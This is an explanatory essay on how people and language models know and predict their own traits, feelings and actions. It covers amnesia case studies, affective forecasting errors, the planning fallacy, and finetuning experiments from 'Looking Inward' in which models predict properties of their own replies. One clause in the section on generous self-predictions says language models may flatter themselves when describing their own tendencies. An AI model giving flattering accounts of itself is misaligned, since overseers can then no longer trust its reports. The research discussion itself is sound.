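The third patient, D.B., was a 78-year-old man who had brain damage after a heart attack. He couldn't recall any event from his life, and he had lost some of his general knowledge. He could answer 42 percent of questions about facts such as his former addresses and the names of his teachers, compared with 92 percent for two healthy people his age, and he believed that British explorers discovered America around 1812. Even so, his ratings of his own traits were about as stable over a week as those of the healthy participants. His ratings also agreed with his daughter's ratings of him as well as the healthy parents' ratings of themselves agreed with their children's ratings of them.

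Klein and colleagues then asked D.B. to rate his daughter. His ratings correlated at 0.23 with her ratings of herself, compared with 0.61 for the healthy parents. The researchers concluded that the brain stores knowledge of one's own traits separately from other general knowledge, including knowledge of other people's traits, and that this store had survived in D.B.

These studies each compare a single patient with two or three controls, and not every patient fits the pattern. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) reports that S.G., who lost memories of his past after his brain was deprived of oxygen, was less certain of his traits than healthy people were. The studies also measure the accuracy of patients' self-descriptions by agreement with a relative or partner. Such agreement shows that the descriptions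 were reasonable, but not that the patients could have predicted what they would do in a particular situation.

### Could the patients be simulating themselves?

The priming and patient studies suggest that people can judge their traits without recalling episodes. They could do this by looking up a summary or by simulating their own behavior, and these studies don't show which.

Juskenaite and colleagues propose that when D.B. considers whether he is autonomous, he may imagine having a problem he doesn't know how to solve, notice that he is inclined to try solving it himself, and conclude that he is autonomous. They call this "introspective computation". It is a sparse kind of self-simulation, because a person only has to sense how he would be inclined to react, without picturing a particular time and place. K.C. might therefore be able to do it even though his injury also left him unable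 to imagine personal events in detail.

The proposal explains why D.B. could describe himself but not his daughter, because he could run only his own decision process. It would also explain how K.C. knew his new personality, since a simulation reflects what a person is like now. The lack of priming is compatible with the proposal too, because people who judged their traits this way would not necessarily activate memories of past behavior.

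Other findings are harder to explain by simulation. If the new college students had been simulating, judging what they were like at the time should have been easiest, but those were the judgments that recalling an incident helped with. W.J. gave somewhat different descriptions of herself in high school and at college, but people cannot directly simulate who they used to be.

K.R., a patient with Alzheimer's disease, described herself as she was before the illness changed her behavior. Klein explains this with the abstraction account. K.R. could no longer add knowledge to semantic memory, so her trait summaries became outdated, whereas K.C. could still update his. Juskenaite and colleagues reply that the case could also fit simulation, because K.R. may have simulated her behavior correctly but failed to see how others would judge it. On this account, in the earlier notation, she could compute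 π(ŝ) but could no longer read off the property g. They point out that patients with frontotemporal dementia, who have fairly good memory in the early stages, are usually unaware of dramatic changes in their personality, while patients with early Alzheimer's disease judge themselves much more accurately despite worse memory.

Juskenaite and colleagues suggest testing patients soon after their personality changes, before they have had time to learn about the change. If these patients described their new traits correctly, they would have to be simulating. As of 2016, Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no such study, so the patients already studied provide good evidence that people can know their traits without remembering specific episodes, but weaker evidence that they rely on stored summaries.

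### How a summary forms

The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others. *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory* (Sivacek, 1978) describes the theory's strong form, in which people have no direct knowledge of their inner states and must infer them from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. Bem himself focused mainly on cases in which a person's inner cues are weak or ambiguous.

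Bem built much of his case on a new interpretation of an experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith, as Wegner and Finstuen (1977) recount. Participants did a boring task and then, for either $1 or $20, told another person that it was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task more favorably. Festinger thought they felt uncomfortable about having lied for so little and changed their minds to reduce the discomfort. Bem thought they had merely observed their own behavior and inferred their attitude from it. If you see a man praise a task for $20, you assume he is doing it for the money, but if he does it for $1, you assume he means it, and he can make the same inference about himself. Later experiments did not settle the dispute, partly because both theories are flexible enough to explain most of the results.

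The theory implies that someone comes to see herself as generous by noticing that she often gives things away when nobody makes her. An outsider who had seen all the same behavior could reach the same conclusion. A summary formed this way would therefore give her privileged access only because she has been present on many more occasions. She may also be a biased observer. Juskenaite and colleagues review evidence that people tend to remember favorable information about themselves better than unfavorable information, and that others usually see them less positively than they see themselves.

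Klein and Loftus originally proposed that people judge their own traits from remembered episodes while they have few relevant ones, and form a summary once they have enough. The results for new college students fit this proposal, and so do judgments about other people. In *Priming Exceptions* (Klein, Cosmides and colleagues, 2001), students judged their mothers' traits. Judging a trait sped up recall of matching episodes when the trait described the mother only moderately, and so had presumably been seen less often, but not when it described her very well. However, *The role of episodic and semantic memory* (1996) revised the proposal after finding that people can have semantic knowledge of their traits, and use it to judge themselves, even when they have little relevant experience.

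People also don't have to go back through old memories to update a summary. Klein cites experiments suggesting that people revise their impressions as they observe new behavior. This would explain how K.C. could learn that he had become reserved even though he soon forgot each time he acted that way.

### From current feelings to general beliefs

If people have both episodes and summaries, they need a way to choose between them. In *Belief and Feeling*, the psychologists Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore (2002) proposed an answer for reports of emotion. They distinguish an emotion, which a person experiences at a particular moment and context, from beliefs about emotion, which are general and not tied to any context. In their accessibility model, people use the most specific information they can still access.

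People answer questions about their emotions using different sources, in roughly this order. If you ask someone how anxious she is now, she can consult the feeling itself. If you ask how anxious she was during yesterday's exam, she can no longer consult the feeling, but she can remember the exam and how she behaved. When she can't remember enough, she uses beliefs about that type of situation, such as "exams make me anxious". If the question doesn't specify a situation, or covers too long a period to remember, she uses a belief about herself in general, such as "I am an anxious person".

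People often have to move down this list because they remember their feelings poorly. Schwarz (2010) writes that once a feeling has passed, people must reconstruct it. Their reconstructions usually agree with what they would have predicted beforehand, but both are often poorly related to what they reported during the experience. We would expect this if people base their memories and predictions on the same beliefs.

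Researchers can use response times to detect when people switch from recalling episodes to consulting general beliefs. In companion experiments, Robinson and Clore asked people how much they had felt various emotions over periods ranging from the last few hours to the last few years. Recalling episodes should take longer for longer periods, which contain more of them, but the length of the period should make little difference if people consult a general belief. People took longer to answer as the period grew from hours to days to weeks, but beyond that their times stopped rising. They apparently recalled episodes for the shorter periods and relied on general beliefs for the longer ones.

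Robinson and Barrett (2009) tested in another way whether people draw on general beliefs about themselves to quickly judge their emotions over long periods. In three studies with 69, 37 and 44 participants, people rated their emotions over periods such as the last couple of months. Faster judgments agreed better with participants' general self-esteem, as expected if they were using those beliefs. This is a correlation, so people with a settled view of themselves might just answer faster, but the result fits the pattern of the response times.

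Robinson and Clore developed the model for reports about the present and past, but it may also explain which source people use for self-prediction. A question like "How do you usually react to criticism?" covers so many occasions that it is easiest to answer from a general belief, so predictions about tendencies should rely heavily on the abstract self-model. When a prediction is about a single situation, people can more easily recall a similar episode or run a simulation. They have no current feeling to consult about a future event, however, so if they don't simulate it, they have to rely on memories and beliefs. Even then, they may fail to use what they know about their own dispositions, as some studies of affective forecasting have found.

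### What a summary leaves out

Summaries save time. In the first of the 1997 experiments, students took about 2 to 2.6 seconds on average to judge a trait, while those in *Priming Exceptions* typically needed more than 5 seconds to recall one relevant incident. But a summary describes how someone behaves in average circumstances, and people always make decisions in particular ones. Klein and colleagues give the example of a friend, Ashley, who is usually calm but gets tense when people discuss abortion. If you are planning a relaxed evening with activists who disagree with her, knowing that she is usually calm will mislead you.

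They therefore proposed that when people retrieve a summary of a trait, they also retrieve episodes that contradict it, which indicate where the summary stops applying. To test this, they repeated the priming experiment with 18 students and 96 trait words. On half the trials, the students had to recall an incident showing the opposite trait, such as a time they were unkind after judging whether "kind" described them. The students took 5.3 seconds to recall an opposite incident after judging whether a trait described them, and 6.8 seconds after defining the trait. As in the earlier experiment, judging a trait first did not speed up recall of incidents that matched it.

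This result is striking because one might expect someone who has just thought about her kindness to remember being kind more easily. But the effect also appeared for traits that did not describe the students, which is puzzling. If a polite person judges whether she is rude and then recalls a polite act more quickly, she has retrieved an example of her normal behavior, which doesn't limit the summary "I am rarely rude". Klein and colleagues reply that the question is about rudeness, so episodes of politeness still show when rudeness doesn't occur. They may be right, but people might also just think of a trait's opposite when they consider whether the trait applies to them.

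The exceptions that come to mind may not be representative either. *The Devil's in the Detail* used a similar task with healthy and depressed people. Healthy people were faster to recall an incident that contradicted a trait after judging a negative trait, but not after judging a positive one. Depressed people showed the reverse. Someone who uses exceptions this selectively can make a more biased prediction than she would from the summary alone.

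If the exceptions have a pattern, a person could summarize that too. Klein and colleagues suggest that people may eventually store an "if-then" statement about when Ashley becomes tense. The idea comes from Walter Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, who argued that personality consists partly of stable links between situations and behavior. In a summer camp study, observers recorded how children reacted when, for example, another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive overall but in different situations, with one lashing out mainly at other children and the other mainly at adults. Many children kept their pattern over the summer, so their average levels of aggression would not have shown a predictable difference between them.

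The camp study shows that behavior has such patterns. The priming experiments don't show whether people know their own patterns, because their questions about traits don't mention a situation. But a person who did know hers would have a more useful abstract self-model. In the meeting with the unfair manager, she could replace "I stand up for people" with "If a friend is unfair, I object, but if a manager is, I keep quiet", and predict that she won't object.

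Profiles of this kind lie between a bare trait and a full simulation. A bare trait leads to the same prediction in every situation where it seems to apply. A profile leads to different predictions for different types of situation, and a simulation's prediction can depend on any detail of the imagined scene. Learning a profile takes more experience than learning a bare trait, because a person has to observe herself several times in each type of situation.

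## What errors in forecasting feelings and actions reveal

People deciding whether to take a job or end a relationship usually try to predict how they will feel afterwards, which psychologists call affective forecasting. Errors in these forecasts can help identify whether someone simulated the event or relied on a summary of their own traits. A simulation should fail when the imagined event differs from the real one, and a trait summary should fail when it doesn't fit the occasion.

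Many forecasts of feelings are accurate. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) describes a simulated dating game in which college students competed for a hypothetical date. All the forecasters expected to be in a better mood if they won than if they lost, and on average the students who won were in a better mood than those who lost. In another study, by Robinson and Clore, people who read descriptions of pictures correctly predicted that a snarling wolf would frighten them more than a kissing couple. We can't infer much from either result about how people made their forecasts, since a generic model of people would give the same answers.

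People more often get the strength of a feeling wrong. Forecasters in the dating game expected winning or losing to affect them more than it affected the players. Wilson and Gilbert call this overestimation the impact bias.

### A preview, a reaction and a correction

Gilbert and Wilson explain such errors with an account of forecasting that Patel and Urry summarize in three steps in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024). A person imagines the event, and this "preview" makes her feel something now, a "premotion". She then makes a forecast from both, taking her present circumstances into account. If you are thinking of moving to another city, you might picture your first evening in an empty apartment and feel gloomy. But you are also tired tonight, so you discount some of the gloom and predict that you would be a little lonely.

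In *Prospection* (2007), Gilbert and Wilson set out when the present reaction is a good guide. In simplified notation:

H₁ = f(e₁, c₁)

H₂ = f(e₂, c₂)

The feelings a person has when she imagines a future event can predict how she will feel when it happens. The prediction is good if the imagined event resembles the real one and the context in which she imagines it affects her feelings in the same way as the context in which it happens.

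The first two steps are a form of self-simulation, in which a person reacts emotionally to an imagined event. The correction requires general knowledge about yourself or about people. To discount your tiredness, for example, you need to know how much being tired lowers your mood. The account therefore combines self-simulation with general knowledge, and a bad forecast could come from either.

Researchers have much more evidence about forecasts than about the reaction thought to precede them. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases with a novel virtual reality-based paradigm* (2023) found only partial support for that reaction in people's bodily responses.

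According to Gilbert and Wilson's *Why the Brain Talks to Itself* (2009), people build previews of future events from memories that may not be typical, leave out incidental features that will affect their feelings, and concentrate on the first moments of an event, when emotions are usually strongest. They also make comparisons that they won't make during the event. In experiments described by Harvard University's news service (2008), participants predicted how much they would enjoy eating potato chips before, after or instead of chocolate or sardines. The other food had a large effect on their predictions but no effect on how much they enjoyed the chips.

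A stored fact such as "I like chips" would give the same prediction whether the chips were next to chocolate or sardines, so the participants must have worked out at least part of their answer on the spot. But they may not have imagined the taste, since they could have just rated chips as worse than chocolate and better than sardines.

### Football, rejection and hunger

Focalism is the tendency to think about one future event and ignore everything else that will be happening then. In *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000), 27 football fans at the University of Virginia predicted how happy they would be in the days after a game about two months away. Some first filled in a "diary" of a day shortly after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend in class, with friends and so on.

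Fans who had not filled in the diary predicted that on the day after a win they would be 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a nine-point scale. Those who had filled it in predicted a rise of only 0.08. Virginia won, but the next day the fans without the diary were 0.14 points below their usual level, and those with it were 0.54 below. The diary cut the average overestimate from 1.57 points to 0.62, though with so few fans this improvement was only marginally significant. Another experiment supports the explanation, because when fans listed what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a weekend game, only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned football.

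In Gilbert and Wilson's account, the preview fails here because it contains the game and little else. The diary gave the fans no new information about football or their own character, so its effect suggests that their forecasts depended on the scene they imagined. But the diary might also have reminded them of a general belief, such as "I'm too busy on Mondays to care about football". Or it may have worked just by interrupting them, since other researchers have lowered people's judgments of their emotions by having them solve anagrams first.

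People also neglect how well they cope. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) use the term "psychological immune system" for the ways people make bad news less painful, such as finding reasons they never wanted a job they didn't get. In one experiment, women at the University of Texas applied for a well-paid task by answering questions into a microphone. Half believed a single business student would decide, using questions of little relevance. The others believed a team of three would decide using relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three independently found her unsuitable. Rejection by the single student should be easier to explain away, because the decision is unfair.

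All the women then received a rejection letter. These are the average forecasts and feelings of the 39 who had made forecasts, as changes from their happiness at the start on a ten-point scale:

| | Forecast, at once | Felt, at once | Forecast, ten minutes later | Felt, ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair decision | −2.10 | −0.40 | −1.90 | 0.00 |
| Fair decision | −2.11 | −0.68 | −2.00 | −1.26 |

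The women expected fairness to make almost no difference to how they felt, but ten minutes later those with an unfair decision felt better than those with a fair one. The researchers think this was because an unfair rejection is easier to rationalize. That is plausible, but coping doesn't explain all the results in the table. When the women first read the letter, before they had much time to cope, they felt less bad than they had predicted. And the gap between the groups grew partly because the women with a fair decision felt worse after ten minutes than at first.

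This error seems to occur in the reaction step. Imagining a rejection can make you sad, but you may not start making excuses until someone has actually rejected you. People can't easily correct for this, because they are mostly unaware of how much they rationalize. By Stich and Nichols's test, people who run their own minds off-line should reproduce quirks they don't know about. The women didn't reproduce this one, so either they simulated only the first moments of the rejection or they didn't simulate at all. Their nearly identical forecasts would also fit a general belief such as "rejection upsets me". Gilbert and colleagues include inaccurate theories about feelings among the causes of overestimation, and *Time heals all wounds?* (2023) examines people's theories of how feelings fade. Such theories would let people predict how long a feeling will last without imagining it.

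The correction step fails when people are calm and have to predict what they will want or do when they are hungry, frightened or in pain. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, call this failure an empathy gap. In *Predicting Hunger*, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some workers chose right after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were hungry. Among those who would receive the snack in the late afternoon, 78 percent of the workers who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56 percent of those who had just eaten.

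The workers understood that hunger would matter. Only 26 percent of those who had just eaten chose an unhealthy snack if it would arrive after lunch. But they didn't adjust enough for hunger they couldn't feel yet. The same thing happened with thirst when Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine being lost in the woods without food or water. About six in ten people who were going to exercise thought thirst would bother them more than hunger, compared with about nine in ten who had just finished.

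Empathy gaps are better evidence for simulation than focalism or the neglect of coping, because eating lunch shouldn't change a stored fact about one's tastes. The errors are also biased toward the person's present state, as we would expect if people simulate. But hunger might instead affect which memories and beliefs come to mind. It's also possible that the office workers didn't predict anything and just picked the snack they wanted at that moment.

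Experiments on embarrassment had a similar result. In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* (2012), people became less willing to sign up for a future embarrassing performance after the researchers made them feel fear or anger unrelated to the performance. Exercise, which reduces anxiety, made them more willing. Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, told Carnegie Mellon University (2012) that people's ample experience of predicting their own behavior isn't enough to overcome the gap. If he is right, people either don't learn a fact like "I lose my nerve in front of an audience" or don't use it when they need it.

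### Do people really overestimate their feelings?

Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues challenged much of this research in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), arguing that the wording of the questions inflates the impact bias. Suppose a researcher asks, "How happy will you be in general a week after your candidate loses?" The question mentions the loss, so people may predict how they will feel about the loss. A week after the election, the researcher asks only, "How happy are you in general?", and people answer about their whole lives. The two answers can differ a lot even if people correctly predicted how the loss would feel. Patel and Urry report that people's forecasts were relatively accurate when both questions referred to the event.

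The football experiment is open to this criticism, because after the game the fans rated their overall happiness on a form that had not yet mentioned the game. Focalism might then describe how people interpret a question rather than how they imagine the future. Still, a fan who answers a question about his general happiness as if only football mattered has made a mistake, even if he correctly predicts how he will feel about football.

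Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that Levine's team had overlooked direct evidence against its claim and underestimated the bias in its analysis of earlier studies. Question wording also doesn't easily explain the results of one version of the dating game, in which participants could take what they believed was a mood-enhancing herbal drug. The doses that forecasters said they would want if they lost were significantly higher than those the actual losers chose. The researchers compared doses, so the result didn't depend on how people interpreted a happiness scale.

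Patel and Urry list recent studies that compared how intensely people expected to feel with how intensely they actually felt. In 16 of the 21 results on negative feelings, people overestimated the intensity, at least for some emotions or outcomes. Results on positive feelings are split about evenly between overestimation and underestimation. People therefore still seem to expect bad feelings to be stronger than they turn out to be, but the list provides little evidence that they exaggerate feelings in general. The list is selective, and Patel and Urry suspect that the results also depend on whether researchers ask about specific emotions, such as fear, or about feeling good or bad overall.

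The results also depend on how researchers define accuracy. They can measure the average difference between what people forecast and what they later feel, or the correlation between the two. Suppose everyone predicts that they will feel two points worse than they do. The average error is large, but the correlation is perfect, because the people who expect to feel worst do feel worst. Patel and Urry cite a meta-analysis that found people inaccurate by the first measure but not by the second. An average error can come from a mistake that everyone makes, such as forgetting about the rest of Monday. For their forecasts to correlate with their feelings, people need information that differs from person to person, about either themselves or their circumstances.

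If forecasts depend on previews, they should be worse for events that people have never experienced. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot imagine what some "transformative" experiences, such as having a first child, will be like for them. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) compared studies of such events with studies of ordinary ones and found that people predicted their happiness with about the same accuracy in both. This is surprising if people forecast by simulating events realistically. They may rely more on general beliefs than Gilbert and Wilson's account suggests, or errors such as focalism may be so large for every event that lack of experience adds little. The two kinds of event also differ in many other ways, which could hide a real effect.

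### Forgetting one's own personality

In *Personality Neglect* (2010), Jordi Quoidbach and Elizabeth Dunn tested whether people also overlook their own personalities when they predict their feelings. In the first study, students predicted how they would feel two weeks after receiving their grades. Students who were generally happier did feel better then, but their general happiness had hardly any influence on their predictions. In the second study, people predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won the 2008 US election. Their optimism and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood) were related to how they felt after the election but not to their predictions.

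We can write the finding as two equations:

feeling = a + b × event + d × disposition

forecast = a′ + b′ × event + d′ × disposition

Quoidbach and Dunn found that d was clearly different from zero but d′ was not. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the research suggests that a cheerful or gloomy disposition may predict future happiness better than any particular event does.

People may simulate when they would predict better by relying on what they know about their own traits. For example, a gloomy person predicting how she will feel two weeks after getting a good grade could reason that she is gloomy most weeks and will probably be gloomy then too. Instead, she imagines getting the grade and predicts that she will be happy.

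But self-simulation should reflect her disposition. It uses her own emotional reactions, so if she is gloomy, her reaction to the imagined grade should be gloomy too. Complete neglect of disposition would be easier to explain if people predicted their feelings from a generic model of how anyone would feel about a good grade.

The finding can be reconciled with simulation if almost everyone feels good when they first see a good grade, and disposition matters more during the ordinary days that follow. Someone who simulates only the moment of seeing the grade would leave out the period when disposition has most of its effect. In that case, personality neglect would be partly a result of focalism. We can't tell from Quoidbach and Dunn's results whether this explanation or the generic model is right.

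People do seem to use their dispositions to predict their feelings when no event distracts them. Colombo, Fernández-Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Affective Forecasting*, asked 85 Spanish students to predict their positive and negative feelings over the next two weeks, then asked them up to three times a day how they felt. Predictions correlated with average experience at 0.45 for positive feelings and 0.43 for negative ones. Students with more symptoms of depression expected to feel worse, and did. The students slightly underestimated both kinds of feeling, but this small difference is hard to interpret because the forecasts and daily reports used different scales.

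People in this study were asked to predict a tendency, and under the accessibility model we would expect them to answer from general beliefs about themselves. So people may know their dispositions well enough but not use that knowledge when a question mentions an exciting event. But the two sets of studies measured different traits in different people, so asking the same people both kinds of question would be a better test.

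### Asking someone who has been there

Someone who trusts neither route can ask another person. Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009) by having women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some women saw the man's photograph and profile, so they could imagine the date for themselves. Others saw only how much a previous woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large as the first group's. Yet most of the women thought the photograph and profile would produce the better prediction.

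A simple model shows why a stranger's report can predict your enjoyment of a date better than imagining the date yourself. Suppose women enjoy a date with a certain man by m on average, but you would enjoy it by m + d, and a stranger who has already dated him reports m + d′. If you use her report as your prediction, your error is the difference between d and d′. If you imagine the date instead, your error is the difference between your imagined and actual enjoyment. The report is more accurate whenever people's enjoyment of the same date differs less from one person to another than imagined enjoyment differs from actual enjoyment.

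Copying the report involves neither self-simulation nor an abstract self-model, so the experiment mainly shows how poor the women's own predictions were. They may have predicted poorly because they lacked information that the previous woman had. She had talked to the man for five minutes, and a photograph doesn't show whether someone is good company. A second experiment partly answers this objection. Participants predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, and they were more accurate if they knew how another person had felt than if they previewed the evaluation itself.

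A stranger's report should be less useful where people differ a lot. If you are much gloomier than the person you ask, her report will be too cheerful for you, and you would have to adjust it using what you know about yourself, which is your abstract self-model. Personality neglect suggests that people may forget to make this adjustment.

### Generous and brave in prediction

People also mispredict their actions, and they tend to flatter themselves, as language models may do when they describe their own tendencies. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell students about an upcoming charity sale of daffodils. Eighty-three percent predicted that they would buy at least one flower, but the students thought that only 56 percent of their peers would. After the sale, 43 percent said they had bought one. In another experiment, students predicted that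 they would give $2.44 of a five-dollar payment to charity and that others would give $1.83. Students who actually had the money gave $1.53.

The students predicted other people's behavior fairly well, so they knew how people behave but didn't apply that knowledge to themselves. When Epley and Dunning showed students how much some other people had given, the students lowered their predictions for their peers but barely changed their predictions for themselves.

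A flattering summary of their own traits would explain why the students overestimated how much they would give. If you believe you are generous, learning that others are stingy gives you no reason to expect less of yourself. But a simulation could produce the same error, because it is easy to imagine giving away money you don't yet have, and the imagined scene may leave out what you would rather buy with it. Some students may also have wanted to impress the experimenter.

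Epley and Dunning's later paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), makes a purely generic explanation less likely. People again predicted their own behavior too favorably on average, more so than they did other people's, but their self-predictions correlated better with what each person did. If everyone had applied the same flattering belief, their predictions could not have distinguished the people who would act from those who wouldn't. They must have used some information specific to themselves, which could have come from self-simulation or an abstract self-model.

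Predictions about standing up to other people are even less accurate. For *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (2009), Kerry Kawakami, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues staged an incident between two men who were working for them. A Black man lightly bumped a white man's knee while leaving a room, and the white man then either said nothing or made a racist remark. A participant, who was not Black, witnessed this and then chose one of the two men as a partner for a task. Other people only read about the incident or watched a video of it, and predicted what they would feel and do. They expected the remark to upset them greatly, and fewer than one in five thought they would choose the white man after hearing it. The people who heard the remark in the room showed little distress, and almost two in three chose him.

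The forecasters may have answered from an abstract self-model that contained a belief like "I don't tolerate racism". They could also have simulated the scene but left out the awkwardness of reacting in front of strangers. People who watched a video of the scene were also badly wrong, even though a video should give a simulation better inputs than a written description and so make it more accurate. This weakens the defense that worked for the garment experiment, namely that simulation fails only when people have poor inputs. But even people who watch a video aren't in the room, where they would have to choose a partner with no time to think.

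An empathy gap doesn't explain this result well either. In an empathy gap, people underestimate a strong emotion they will feel later, but these forecasters predicted more distress than the participants reported. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance's study of job interviews comes closer. According to Wilson and Gilbert, women who read about an interviewer's sexually harassing questions predicted that they would feel mainly anger and very little fear. Women who faced the questions in what they thought was a real interview mostly felt fear, and relatively few reported anger. Many of the forecasters also said they would refuse to answer at least one question, but all the women in the interview answered every one. Wilson and Gilbert say the forecasters failed to grasp how complex the situation was, which would be a fault in the preview. The forecasters might equally have relied on the general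 belief that harassment makes people angry.

Both studies resemble the meeting with the unfair manager, in which someone who believes "I stand up for people" predicts that they will object and then doesn't. They show that confident predictions of this kind can be wrong. Nobody recorded how the forecasters reached their answers, so the studies don't show that simulating the situation would have produced better predictions.

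### The outside view

We know more about how people think when they predict how long a task will take them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to expect a project to go faster than similar projects went. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross demonstrated it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) with 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses. On average, the students predicted they would need 34 more days. When asked how long it would take if everything went as badly as it could, they gave an average answer of 49 days. They took 55 days on average, and only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted.

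In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school assignment. The students mostly talked about their plans and rarely mentioned earlier assignments, although they knew they had often finished late. When people did recall a missed deadline, they tended to blame an unusual event they didn't expect to happen again, such as a broken computer. Their predictions improved when the researchers asked them to work out how their past experience applied to the present task.

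This looks like simulation, since the students imagined a week of work step by step and predicted they would finish on the day the imagined work ended. It may not be self-simulation in the strict sense, however, because they imagined a plan, which describes what a person intends to do. A student may have planned to work on Saturday morning without asking herself whether she would really open her laptop. Wishful thinking could also contribute, since students want to finish early and may use an ambitious date to motivate themselves.

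Kahneman distinguishes the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, from the outside view, which ignores most of those details and relies on how similar cases turned out. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) illustrates the difference with a team that Kahneman had joined to write a school curriculum. Everyone on the team, including an expert on curricula, gave an estimate between 18 and 30 months. When Kahneman then asked the expert how long comparable teams had taken, he answered that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team finished after eight years.

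The outside view, which bases a forecast on how similar projects turned out, is often more accurate because the record of finished projects includes the effects of problems nobody could have listed in advance. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of going smoothly. The chance that all ten go smoothly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A person who imagines each step will find nothing wrong with any of them and expect the whole plan to work. If she knows that most projects like hers run late, she can predict a delay without knowing which step will cause it.

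Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to combine the two views. In simplified form, it is:

prediction = M + r × (I − M)

M is the average for similar cases, I is the inside estimate, and r measures how well such estimates usually distinguish between cases. It ranges from 0, where you would ignore the inside estimate, to 1, where you would trust it completely. If theses like yours take 55 days on average, your inside estimate is 34 days and r is 0.3, you should predict about 49 days.

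The formula gives some weight to a person's own estimate because an estimate can be biased and still informative. In the thesis study, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later. Students overall took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, so a student could multiply her estimate by 1.6, turning a 20-day plan into 32 days. This corrects for the average delay while still using what she knows about her own thesis.

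The outside view can use different routes, depending on whose cases a person considers. A student who predicts from other people's theses relies on a generic model, while one who predicts from her own earlier assignments relies on a record, or on an abstract self-model once she has summarized that record as "I usually finish a week late". Either way, she has to choose which cases count as similar, and a different choice can give a very different prediction. If she used to work nights and has just quit her job, she may be right to expect to finish sooner than her record suggests, but the thesis students also thought they had good reasons to expect this time to be different.

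## How language models may simulate their own answers

Researchers can rarely see how people predict their own behavior. With language models, they can run experiments that would be impossible with people, such as retraining a model so that it behaves differently, or giving a second model exactly the same evidence about the first. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did both in *Looking Inward*. They also proposed that models predict their own behavior by self-simulation, and much of the later research tests or disputes this idea.

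### Training a model to predict itself

Each question in their experiments contains another prompt, such as one asking for the next animal after "sheep, lion, cow". The researchers give the model this inner prompt alone and record its reply. In a separate conversation, they ask the model to suppose it had received the inner prompt and to name the second character of its output. If the model's recorded reply is "horse", the correct prediction is "o".

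The researchers ask for a property of the reply because, if they asked for the whole reply, the model could ignore the words around the inner prompt and simply answer it. They also forbid chain of thought so that the model can't simulate itself in writing, for example by writing down "horse" before picking out its second letter.

To train a model on such questions, Binder and colleagues collected its replies to ordinary prompts, worked out the properties of those replies, and finetuned the model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions with the correct answers. The training prompts came from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, science questions and choices about seeking wealth. They reserved six other datasets for testing, including sequences of animals, sentences from stories and choices about self-preservation. The properties stayed the same, so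 a model that had learned to give the second letter of the country it would name had to do the same for an animal.

Before training, the models did about as well as a predictor that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. In the conference version of *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025), training raised accuracy on the test datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 26.4 to 48.5 percent for Meta's Llama 70B, and from 16.3 to 37.3 percent for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Some of this gain probably came from learning to answer at all, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted refusals as wrong predictions.

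### Comparing the model with an outsider

Binder and colleagues used cross-prediction to check whether the model had only learned patterns in the training examples, such as a habit of naming farm animals. They trained GPT-4o on Llama 70B's behavior, using the same number and kinds of examples that Llama had received. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8 percent of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly 48.5 percent of the time, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model.

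They also ran the comparison in the other direction, because one of the models might have been better at this kind of task. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent. Only GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage over other models in predicting itself, at 0.8 percentage points.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the outsiders, because the questions addressed them as "you" while the correct answers described a different model. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome any confusion. But in a separate analysis, more examples didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples.

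Self-simulation would explain why the outsider, GPT-4o, stops improving. GPT-4o has to learn Llama's policy π from examples, including which animal Llama would name after any given list. Llama already has that policy, so it only needs to learn to apply g, the rule that picks out a property, to a reply it can already produce.

The result still does not prove that Llama used information missing from the examples. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that when one outsider fails to predict a fact, a better one might derive it from the same data.

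### Changed behavior and unlikely answers

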